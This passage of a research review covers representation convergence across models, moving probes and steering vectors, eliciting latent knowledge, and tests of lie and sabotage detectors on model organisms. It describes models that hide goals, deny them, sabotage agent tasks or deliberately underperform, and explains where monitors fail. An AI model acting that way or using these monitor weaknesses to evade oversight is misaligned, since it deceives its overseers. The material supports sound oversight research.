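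To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network many times, so that images no longer match their captions, and recompute the highest score each time. They then replace the raw score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ, where τ is a score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. With τ = 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another but not on the distances between them.

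Koepke and colleagues question even the finding that different models give items similar neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model can match it to a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times chance, but the two models' closest neighbours rarely match. The overlap remained stable when the number of neighbours compared was kept at 1% of the collection. Vision and language models therefore group items into similar broad categories but differ on finer distinctions.

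You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the agreement isn't only local. They connect all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, and find that more capable models increasingly share the tree's connections. Agreement weakens when they also require the lengths to match. They weight each shared connection by exp(−|ln d − ln d′|/τ), where d and d′ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ is now the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 but only 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. Some of the weakening is therefore inevitable, because at the stricter settings a connection counts for little unless its lengths are almost identical.

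*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough re-analysis. It shows that such a tree always connects each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these connections make up about 88% of those the models share. The tree therefore adds little evidence of agreement at larger scales. The paper also shows that Gröger's correction can remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, but the correlation kept its sign when fixed layers were compared instead of the best-matching pair of layers.

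Their results also show that all these trends are fragile. In the BLOOMZ family, at the middle layer, larger language models were more similar to vision models by both CKA and neighbour overlap. Both trends reversed without a processing step that caps unusually large activations. The LLaMA-1 comparison covers only three model sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi, Han and colleagues seem right to conclude that convergence of the overall geometry remains an open question.

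Koepke's team found that the original trend levels off for recent language models, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for it. With detailed, accurate captions, Herbst's team found a correlation of 0.66 between neighbour overlap and a language model's score on a general knowledge test, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. However, they used ten neighbours among 1,024 images, the coarse scale at which Koepke's team also found agreement.

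With better captions, the neighbour overlap between separately trained vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The vision-language overlap was higher than that between CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained together to match images with captions. Neighbour overlap is therefore a poor guide to how easily one representation can be translated into another.

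### Agreement between language models

Most of this dispute is about images and text. The evidence is more encouraging for comparisons between language models, which matter to an overseer replacing one language model with another. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families detailed descriptions of images. Within each category of image, the models ranked the distances between descriptions in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Shi, Han and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds, and found that their neighbour overlap hardly changed as the collection grew from 256 inputs to 16,384. Over the same range, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But these inputs describe everyday scenes, and the models' agreement about them may not extend to concepts such as deception.

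More training data won't necessarily make two networks more similar. Shi, Han and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear autoencoders, in which the decoder can undo any invertible change to the activations. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs met their criteria for similarity at any finite sample size, because each run kept traces of its random starting weights. With the penalty, pairs were reliably similar from 4,096 examples upward. The theory fit image networks less well. With 250,000 images, the outputs of the layer they studied had similar neighbours in all 96 pairs of runs, even without the penalty.

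### Moving probes and steering vectors

A direct test of whether two models share a concept is to take a direction from one model and use it in the other. Researchers usually begin by running the same texts through both models and fitting a linear map between their activations. They then have to apply the map differently to transfer probes than to transfer steering vectors.

A probe and a steering vector that share a direction in one model can need different directions in another. Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A but doubles the first, so that A's activation (3, 1) corresponds to (6, 1) in B. A probe on A with direction (1, 1) gives 3 + 1 = 4. The equivalent probe on B has direction (0.5, 1), since 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4. But if researchers steer A by adding (1, 1), its activation becomes (4, 2), which corresponds to (8, 2) in B, so the equivalent steering vector in B is (2,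 1). In general, if matrix M maps A's activations to B's and matrix N maps B's to A's, a steering vector v becomes Mv and a probe w becomes Nᵀw.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both rules on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using two concepts: whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. They fitted the maps on neutral text, so they needed paired activations but no labels for the concept in the new model. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the new model's own probes. For example, if the new model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.90, a transferred probe would score between about 0.82 and 0.86.

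Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The gap is also hard to interpret because the
percentages measure a share of AUROC for probes and a share of a change in behaviour for steering. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that a direction which detects a concept in the new model can also correct the model's behaviour. Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept wasn't the best for steering. A good probe avoids directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons, while steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between the two groups' average activations.

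Other studies fit the map differently:

- *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) needs no paired texts. It matches the vectors that two models use to score the same word fragments as outputs, so the models must have fragments in common. Steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion version.
- *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) uses the same method, with 100,000 word fragments, to move a probe's direction from a model trained for one task to a general reasoning model.
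- *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps steering vectors from small models to large ones. Its formula also adds the map's constant shift to the vector, although the shift should cancel, because a steering vector is a difference between activations.
- *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on one set of concepts and tests it on others. This is a stronger test than reusing the same concepts, because the map can't have learned the answers.

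Jha and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings, which summarise a whole passage in one vector, between models without using paired examples. They trained a translator so that converting an embedding to the other model's space and back returns the original. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones. Koepke and colleagues caution that such results come from restricted settings. Even at a similarity of 0.92, about 15% of a vector's squared length is in the wrong directions, which is enough to lose a rare concept.

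### Change under fine-tuning

Companies update models more often than they replace them. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, such as examples of helpful answers. Because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, an overseer can try the old probe on the new version without fitting a map. But fine-tuning can change a model's representations considerably. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's representations became less similar to those of language models after fine-tuning on image classification.

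A probe can fail after fine-tuning even if the concept's direction hasn't moved. Suppose a lie detector uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) and raises an alarm when the score is above 2. A lie with activation (3, 1) scores 2.6. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by (−1, −0.5), the same lie scores 1.6 and no longer triggers the alarm. Scores for honest answers also fall by 1, so lies still score higher and the AUROC is unchanged. The overseer only has to lower the threshold, but can't tell this from the AUROC. If fine-tuning instead moves the concept to a direction at right angles to the old one, no threshold will work and the probe needs retraining.

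Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, which Barez and colleagues call model diffing, could also show what fine-tuning has added or removed. A dictionary trained on both versions seems well suited to this because it separates shared features from those specific to one version. However, a penalty on the size of a feature's contribution can make a weakened feature look as if it has disappeared. Suppose a feature should contribute c to the activation in one version, but its learned contribution is the x that minimises (c − x)² + λx. The solution is x = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a contribution of 2 becomes 1.5, while 0.4 becomes zero. If fine-tuning weakened a feature for deception from 2 to 0.4, the feature would seem to be missing from the fine-tuned version. Researchers can check this by looking for the original direction in that version's activations and testing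 whether changing it still affects the output.

### When to rebuild a monitor

After fine-tuning, the overseer should test the old monitor on labelled examples before relying on it again. These should include many honest answers, because a small shift in the readings can greatly increase the number of false alarms. If the monitor still ranks the examples correctly, resetting the threshold may be enough. If the overseer also uses the direction to correct the model, they should test that intervention separately. No similarity score can replace these checks, because two versions of a model can be nearly identical overall and still differ on the one concept the monitor reads.

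A direction found in one model is useless in a separately trained model without a map between the two. An overseer who has labelled examples for testing a transferred probe could use some of them to train a new probe instead, and in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments the new probe usually worked better. Transfer saves the most work when labels are scarce, or when researchers found the concept without labels, as Schut and colleagues did with the vectors they extracted from AlphaZero. In the second case, they would have to test whether the transferred direction is still useful in the new network, for example by repeating the teaching experiment.

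## The argument over overseeing a system that knows more than its overseer

An overseer can test a monitor on labelled examples only if somebody can supply the labels. When an AI system understands a situation better than its overseers do, the overseers can't label the cases that matter most. They have to fit the concept to cases they can judge and hope it still means the same thing in the others.

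### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the best-known account of this problem. In a simplified version of its example, a diamond is kept in a vault, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after a series of actions. The owner picks actions whose forecast shows the diamond in place. But a forecast can also show this because a thief will swap the diamond for a fake. To forecast the pictures correctly, the predictor may have had to predict what the thief would do, in which case its activations contain information that the pictures don't. The owner therefore trains a second network, the reporter, to read those activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

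The owner can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters do equally well on those cases. A direct translator gives the answer the predictor has computed, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would infer from the pictures.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Owner's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
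| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | There | There | There |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief slowly raises a screen showing the diamond, then takes it | The screen going up | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames | A diamond | None, because nobody can tell | Gone | There |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last case, and the owner has no label for it. If the owner wrongly labelled it "there", training would penalise the direct translator and favour the human simulator.

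Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world, so an honest agent can be wrong. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method isn't biased toward any of the agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern the agent can learn, every optimal agent simulates the evaluator.

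The first result shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that favor some agents over others based on their internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. But a probe doesn't avoid the problem just by reading activations, because researchers still choose its direction by fitting labels. If the activations contain one direction for "the diamond is there" and another for "a person would think so", both fit the labelled cases in the table.

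### Proposals and counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to make training favour the direct translator. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes. ARC looked for any conceivable network on which a proposal would fail, and found counterexamples even to the winning proposals.

Some entrants wanted to reward answers that vary with the predictor's activations. A real diamond and a perfect fake produce the same pictures, so a human simulator gives the same answer for both, but a direct translator does not. However, a human simulator could earn the reward by using the activations as random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider open.

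Another proposal was to penalise abrupt changes in the answers. Suppose that in a series of thefts the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. The direct translator answers "gone" every time, but the human simulator suddenly switches to "there". The penalty would work if similar activations always represented similar situations. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but barely changes the activation. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too.

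Limiting how many activations the reporter can read also fails, because working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out what is true.

Nobody has shown that real networks resemble these counterexamples. The counterexamples are a good reason to doubt that any of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but an overseer can't use them to estimate how often the proposals would fail in practice. ARC expects ordinary training to work in small artificial versions of the vault, because there the human simulator is no easier to learn than the direct translator. The danger grows when the predictor's model of the world is so complicated that translating it is harder than imitating a person. Success with today's small test cases is therefore weak evidence about the situation that worries ARC.

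The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later tried to avoid translation altogether. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason why the predictor forecasts pictures of a diamond, then checking whether the same reason applies to a new forecast. Normally the pictures stay the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. After the swap they stay the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. An overseer could notice the difference without any labelled examples of theft. However, ARC had no adequate definition of a "reason", and thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible. A harmless change in how the pictures arise might also cause a false alarm.

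### Ontology identification and natural latents

An "ontology" here is the set of things and properties a system uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the task of finding what in that description corresponds to a human idea. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its 2021 report, calls this kind of mapping the core difficulty. A simple predictor might keep a list of objects that includes the diamond. A more complex one might simulate atoms and photons, in which case the diamond is one arrangement of atoms among many and has no variable of its own. A probe for "diamond" that works well on the first predictor might find nothing in the second.

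Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables. Without that assumption, it isn't even clear what honesty requires when somebody asks the agent about something its model of the world doesn't contain.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has done most to develop, offers a reason for optimism. It holds that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so that very different minds will tend to arrive at them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, which the paper calls latents. Each agent's latent must account for everything that connects the two observations. Alice's latent Λ is natural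 if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observation is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. It can be measured from either of two distant portions of the gas, and someone who already knows it learns almost nothing more about one portion by examining the other.

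If Alice's latent Λ is natural, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Bob's latent must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, and redundancy makes Λ part of that. Only natural latents guarantee this. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since the two observations are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent would then have to be computable from X₁ alone, and by the same argument from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

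The result also holds approximately. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and Alice's latent is whether most flips in the first batch were heads. Knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average. By the theorem, any agent that explains the flips by the coin's bias can work out Alice's latent with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

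The theorem is much less reassuring in the vault example. A system that knows more than its overseer will often make better predictions, so the two may not assign the same probabilities to the observations. Even when they do, the natural latent may be the wrong concept. Suppose two cameras film the pedestal, and a thief always fools both or neither. Each camera reveals whether the diamond *appears* to be there, and this appearance accounts for everything the two cameras have in common, so it is a natural latent. The diamond's actual presence fails the redundancy condition, because neither camera can reveal a theft that fools them both. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation for the human simulator's concept but not for the direct translator's.

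The approximate version doesn't solve this. If one in a thousand pictures of a diamond shows a fake, a picture leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether the real diamond is there, so "The diamond is there" nearly satisfies the redundancy condition. A translation could still be wrong about every fake while staying within the theorem's tolerance.

Wentworth and Lorell cite as evidence that concepts converge in practice that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that researchers find human ideas in neural networks, and that Huh and colleagues found similar representations in different networks. Koepke and colleagues have since weakened the last point by showing that vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions, and the distinction between a diamond and a perfect copy of one is very fine.

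### The strong feature hypothesis

Both sides of this dispute assume that the system contains something to translate, which some interpretability researchers doubt. The "strong feature hypothesis" is their name for the view that everything a network computes consists of directions, each representing one idea that a person can understand on its own. If this were true, researchers could in principle list every feature, check the list for dangerous ones and declare the network safe.

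The circle that represents the days of the week already counts against the part about directions. The critics' main objection is more general. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. An explicit representation is a distinct part of a system that stands for something, like a cell in a spreadsheet. A system represents something tacitly if its behavior reflects that thing but no distinct part stands for it. Suppose a chess program prefers one move to another because a very deep search gave the first a higher expected value. The program records its choice, but no part of it stands for the reason. Similarly, a bacterium behaves in ways that spread its genes without representing that goal anywhere. If an AI system pursued a harmful goal in this way, a complete list of its features would not include the goal.

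Some explicit features would also be hard to recognise. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Researchers who interpret features by looking at the texts that activate them would probably not understand such a feature. Even an intelligible label can explain little, since a feature labelled "Arabic text" might respond to the grammar or only to the alphabet.

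Defenders of feature-finding can reply that a monitor for lies needs one direction that works, not a complete list of features. The critics largely accept this. They agree that many concepts have directions, but object to using a list of features to show that something is absent. Game-playing networks suggest a further reply, that planning doesn't have to be tacit. Jenner and colleagues located information about future moves in Leela, and Bush and colleagues did the same in a Sokoban network. But both teams had decided beforehand which moves to look for, and a full chess engine runs its search outside the network that Jenner's team examined.

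Networks may instead consist of separable features, many of which mean nothing to people. Present methods can't easily distinguish this possibility from the critics' view. Either way, no list of understandable features will give an overseer a full account of what the network does.

### Looking for truth in activations

The first experiments on the problem used questions that people could answer, so that researchers could check the results. In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for a direction that represents truth without using any labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the two probabilities, training minimised

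(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six language models and ten sets of questions, the method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. The result was exciting because a method that needs no human labels can't learn human mistakes from them.

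Other properties besides truth behave like this. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach a loss of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, if half of the questions end with the word "banana", a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for those questions, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and confident, but they would depend only on the word "banana". The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the team tested this by adding random words to the questions. The probes often learned to detect those words. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, probes often learned her opinion instead of the right answer. This is close to the human simulator, and it happened without any human labels. The method needs some reason beyond consistency to prefer truth to other prominent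 properties.

Mallen and colleagues tested probes trained with labels in the same year. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was Alice. They then tested whether probes trained on Alice's questions could find the right answers to Bob's. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the model's AUROC for Alice and its AUROC for Bob, and 75% on questions harder than those in the probe's training data. For example, if a model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.9 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob, a probe that closed 89% of the gap would score about 0.82 on Bob's questions.

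This is good evidence that a correct answer can remain readable when a model gives a wrong one. But the researchers created the mistakes themselves, in models that still needed the correct answers for Alice. A model that had learned to simulate its evaluators everywhere would not need them. Even the harder questions had answers that people could check.

More recent work has tested more strictly whether probes reveal hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as a probe on the activations. A probe can therefore seem to reveal hidden knowledge when it is only detecting clues in the visible text. To exclude such clues, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and gave the model a candidate for its final position. Every wrong candidate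 was the correct answer for some other path, so the candidate alone did not show whether it was correct.

On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59. Guessing would score 0.5. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing down its steps, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the researchers concluded that there was essentially no hidden answer. The short-path result shows more clearly that a model can have knowledge it doesn't express, though the amount is modest and the task is very simple.

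Other researchers train the model to report on itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) teaches a model a second personality that judges the first one's responses. In a model with 14 billion parameters, its judgements on familiar topics were 93.9% accurate, compared with 88.2% for the best linear probe, and the advantage was larger on new topics. It also detected reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) with 96% accuracy in a model that Anthropic had built to study such behaviour, although the second personality's training included no examples of reward hacking. The generalisation is impressive, but people could judge all the test cases, so a second personality that had learned to predict a careful evaluator's conclusions could have scored just as well.

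*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to deal with that ambiguity. It trains a model under several levels of oversight and tells it which level applies, so that developers can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The differences between levels give the model information about what better oversight changes, but no training example comes from an ideal evaluator. Because the training data fit both possibilities, the model might extrapolate to the truth or to what a person somewhat better informed than the best evaluator in training would approve.

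### What the chess result adds

The grandmaster study is mainly relevant to ontology identification. Many of the concepts Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero seem to build on familiar ideas, which fits the natural abstraction hypothesis better than the idea that AlphaZero's concepts are wholly alien. But the team kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts the players couldn't have learned.

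It also provides little evidence about a hidden theft. Both players in a chess game can see the whole board, AlphaZero shows the move it prefers, and anyone who doubts the move can test it by playing on from the position or consulting another engine. There is no equivalent way to check for a theft from the vault.

Even so, the study has a mild version of the same ambiguity, because a grandmaster who matches AlphaZero's move may have learned only to predict it. When a grandmaster disputed AlphaZero's forced draw, the researchers could examine the disagreement because people understand the position well enough to argue about it.

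Leela's forgotten puzzles are closer to the vault example, because the network's middle layers favour the winning move but its output doesn't. Researchers knew the move was correct because they already had the solutions. In a more realistic test, weak players without the solutions would use the network's activations to decide which of its moves to trust. Researchers could then use a strong engine to check how often the players were right.

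## Controlled tests of concept detectors in language models

Researchers test detectors on cases they set up themselves, because nobody can label the cases that worry overseers most. They instruct a language model to lie, or train one to pursue a hidden goal, and check whether a detector flags the lie or the goal. Most of this work targets deception, sabotage and high-stakes requests, where a bad answer could do serious harm.

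### Building a detector

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built a deception probe for the language model Llama 3.3 70B, and many later studies start from it. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the training data are factual statements that follow an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. Each statement stops five words before its end, and the probe learns from one layer's activations at the last five remaining tokens (words or parts of words). The statements themselves don't reveal which instruction came before them, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

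To score a whole response, the probe averages its scores over the response's tokens. Researchers set the alarm threshold using ordinary, harmless conversations, usually so that 1% of them trigger an alarm. They then test the probe in situations unlike its training data. The situations Goldowsky-Dill's team used included a model hiding insider trading from its boss and a model deliberately doing badly on a safety test. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was the best of several kinds of probe at separating deceptive responses from unrelated text.

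The threshold for flagging a response is easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill's team reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney's team repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless conversations, instead of from each conversation's average score. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of deceptive responses caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

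For example, suppose that of 100 harmless conversations, 97 have 200 tokens each, all scoring near 0, and three have 10 tokens each, all scoring near 1. The short conversations contain 0.15% of the tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed will be near 0, but it will flag 3% of the conversations.

### Rare cases and high-stakes requests

Even a correct threshold can produce mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare. The detector in the earlier example catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and 1 case in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 cases, it raises 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise this share to 47%. Sending every alarm to a second detector of the same quality would leave 81 real alarms and about 10 false ones if the two made independent errors. If the same misleading words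 trigger both, the second detector will remove far fewer of the false alarms.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of monitoring on requests where the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical questions. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. In early versions, particular words revealed the correct label, so the team removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. They fitted the probes to layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, which had performed best in cross-validation.

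On six other datasets, most with real text, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. This is about as good as a medium-sized language model reading the same text, but the probes use roughly a millionth of the compute because they reuse activations the monitored model has already produced. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes requests, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone if false alarms directly affect users.

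They recommend using the probe as a first filter. In their version, a language model scores only the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, and the two scores are then averaged. In one comparison, this performed as well as using a fine-tuned language model on every case, while running that model on only 40% of them. However, half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly at the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary cases. If only 1 in 1,000 were high-stakes, nearly all the cases near the median would be ordinary, and it would make more sense to send the language model the cases with the highest probe scores.

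The tests were also easier than real use because the team dropped cases that GPT-4o found ambiguous. On difficult examples that the team wrote by hand, the probe flagged a harmless question about leaving through an emergency exit because it contained the word "emergency", and it could miss a request that mentioned "responsible money laundering". Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably.

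### Sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues ran the largest test so far in *Telling FIBS* (2026), looking for sabotage by AI agents. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. They avoided the question of intent by labelling knowing falsehoods (statements the model believes to be false). In nearly all of these cases, the conversation itself shows that the statement is false. For example, a model may read the right answer, give a wrong one, and then reply "Yes" when asked "Did you answer accurately?" FIBS includes honest and dishonest answers followed by honest and dishonest replies, so a probe can't succeed just by treating "Yes" as a lie.

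The team used the same kind of question to monitor agents. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested. They filled in its reply, first as "No" and then as "Yes", and subtracted the probe's score for "Yes" from its score for "No". If the probe gives 0.9 to "No" and 0.2 to "Yes", the difference is 0.7, which suggests that "No" is a lie. Subtracting cancels any tendency of the probe to score everything in a particular conversation highly. The probes ranged from linear ones to a small transformer that processes the whole final exchange at six layers.

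They tested the probes in two collections of simulated computer tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs the agent had only its ordinary task, while in others it was also instructed to secretly complete a harmful side task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was much larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards than a monitor using Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

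This is strong evidence that probes can compete with text monitors, but the comparison somewhat favours the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that their probes outperformed every such monitor, but for one of the three largest agents, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more sabotage in SHADE-Arena at the 1% rate than any probe did. Some other commercial models did poorly because their providers blocked many requests.

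The text monitors also had no access to the agent's system prompt, while the agent's activations may carry traces of an instruction to sabotage. A model that sabotages without being told to would have no such instruction to detect. Detecting the instruction can't explain the whole result, because the instruction was also present in the steps before the sabotage began, which counted as harmless.

False alarms are still a problem. The team set each threshold on the same steps they used for testing, so the 1% rate might not hold on new ones. The rate is also per step, so if errors were independent, an honest run of 30 steps would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. In BashArena's long runs, the general question caused too many false alarms, so the team asked specifically about "a hidden side task". They chose this question after comparing several on the same runs, and an overseer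 who doesn't know what to expect might not think of it.

### Lies that the conversation doesn't reveal

A text monitor can catch sabotage because the harmful actions appear in the record. But when a model denies having a hidden goal, the denial alone doesn't show whether the model is lying, because an honest model could say the same thing. Researchers study such lies using model organisms, which are models trained to behave badly in a known way.

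Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 such models. Some acted on a fixed belief about the user's gender but denied having it. To check that the belief was real, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on it without mentioning it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending can reveal the speaker's gender. With the newer of the two base models, the translations and other answers matched the trained gender in 78% of such cases, compared with 49% for a Llama-based model from an earlier benchmark.

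They then compared the models trained to lie with models that were only told to lie. The detectors were the Apollo probe, a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", and a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so a detector that never flags an answer scores 0.5.

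| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's accuracy on trained lies is close to chance, but its AUROC is not, so part of the problem is the threshold, as in the earlier fine-tuning example. An overseer with some labelled lies from the same model could recover some of the lost accuracy by adjusting the threshold. If the model had a hidden goal that nobody suspected, the overseer would have no such labelled lies.

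A language model that read the suspects' written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, the researchers kept only lies in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage. They conclude that current detectors might help in a wider audit but can't support a high-confidence claim such as "this model does not have this goal". They didn't train their models to evade the detectors, and a detector can weaken when a model is optimised against it.

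Hollinsworth's team got better results on seven of the same kinds of organism and one of their own, although their training data contained hardly any lies of this sort. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The team also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities of it admitting and denying the lie. This much simpler method did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. In these models, much of the evidence of lying seems to reach the output probabilities, even when the model's answer is a denial.

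They also tested models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. These scores are less surprising given that another language model assigned the labels by reading the answers. The team used only answers that this model rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, so the probes may have learned to recognise the style of official statements.

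In a third test, the team found questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then gave it a hint pointing to a different answer. They kept only responses that didn't mention the hint, so the text didn't show whether the answer matched the one the model gave without it. The best probes were nearly perfect on most of the larger models, but so was comparing output probabilities.

The team's own model organism shows a more basic limit. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the denials made to business customers. When free users asked the same question, it flagged only 2% of the answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. An overseer who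 questions a model only in its harmless character could therefore find nothing, even with an excellent probe.

### Whether the model is lying at all

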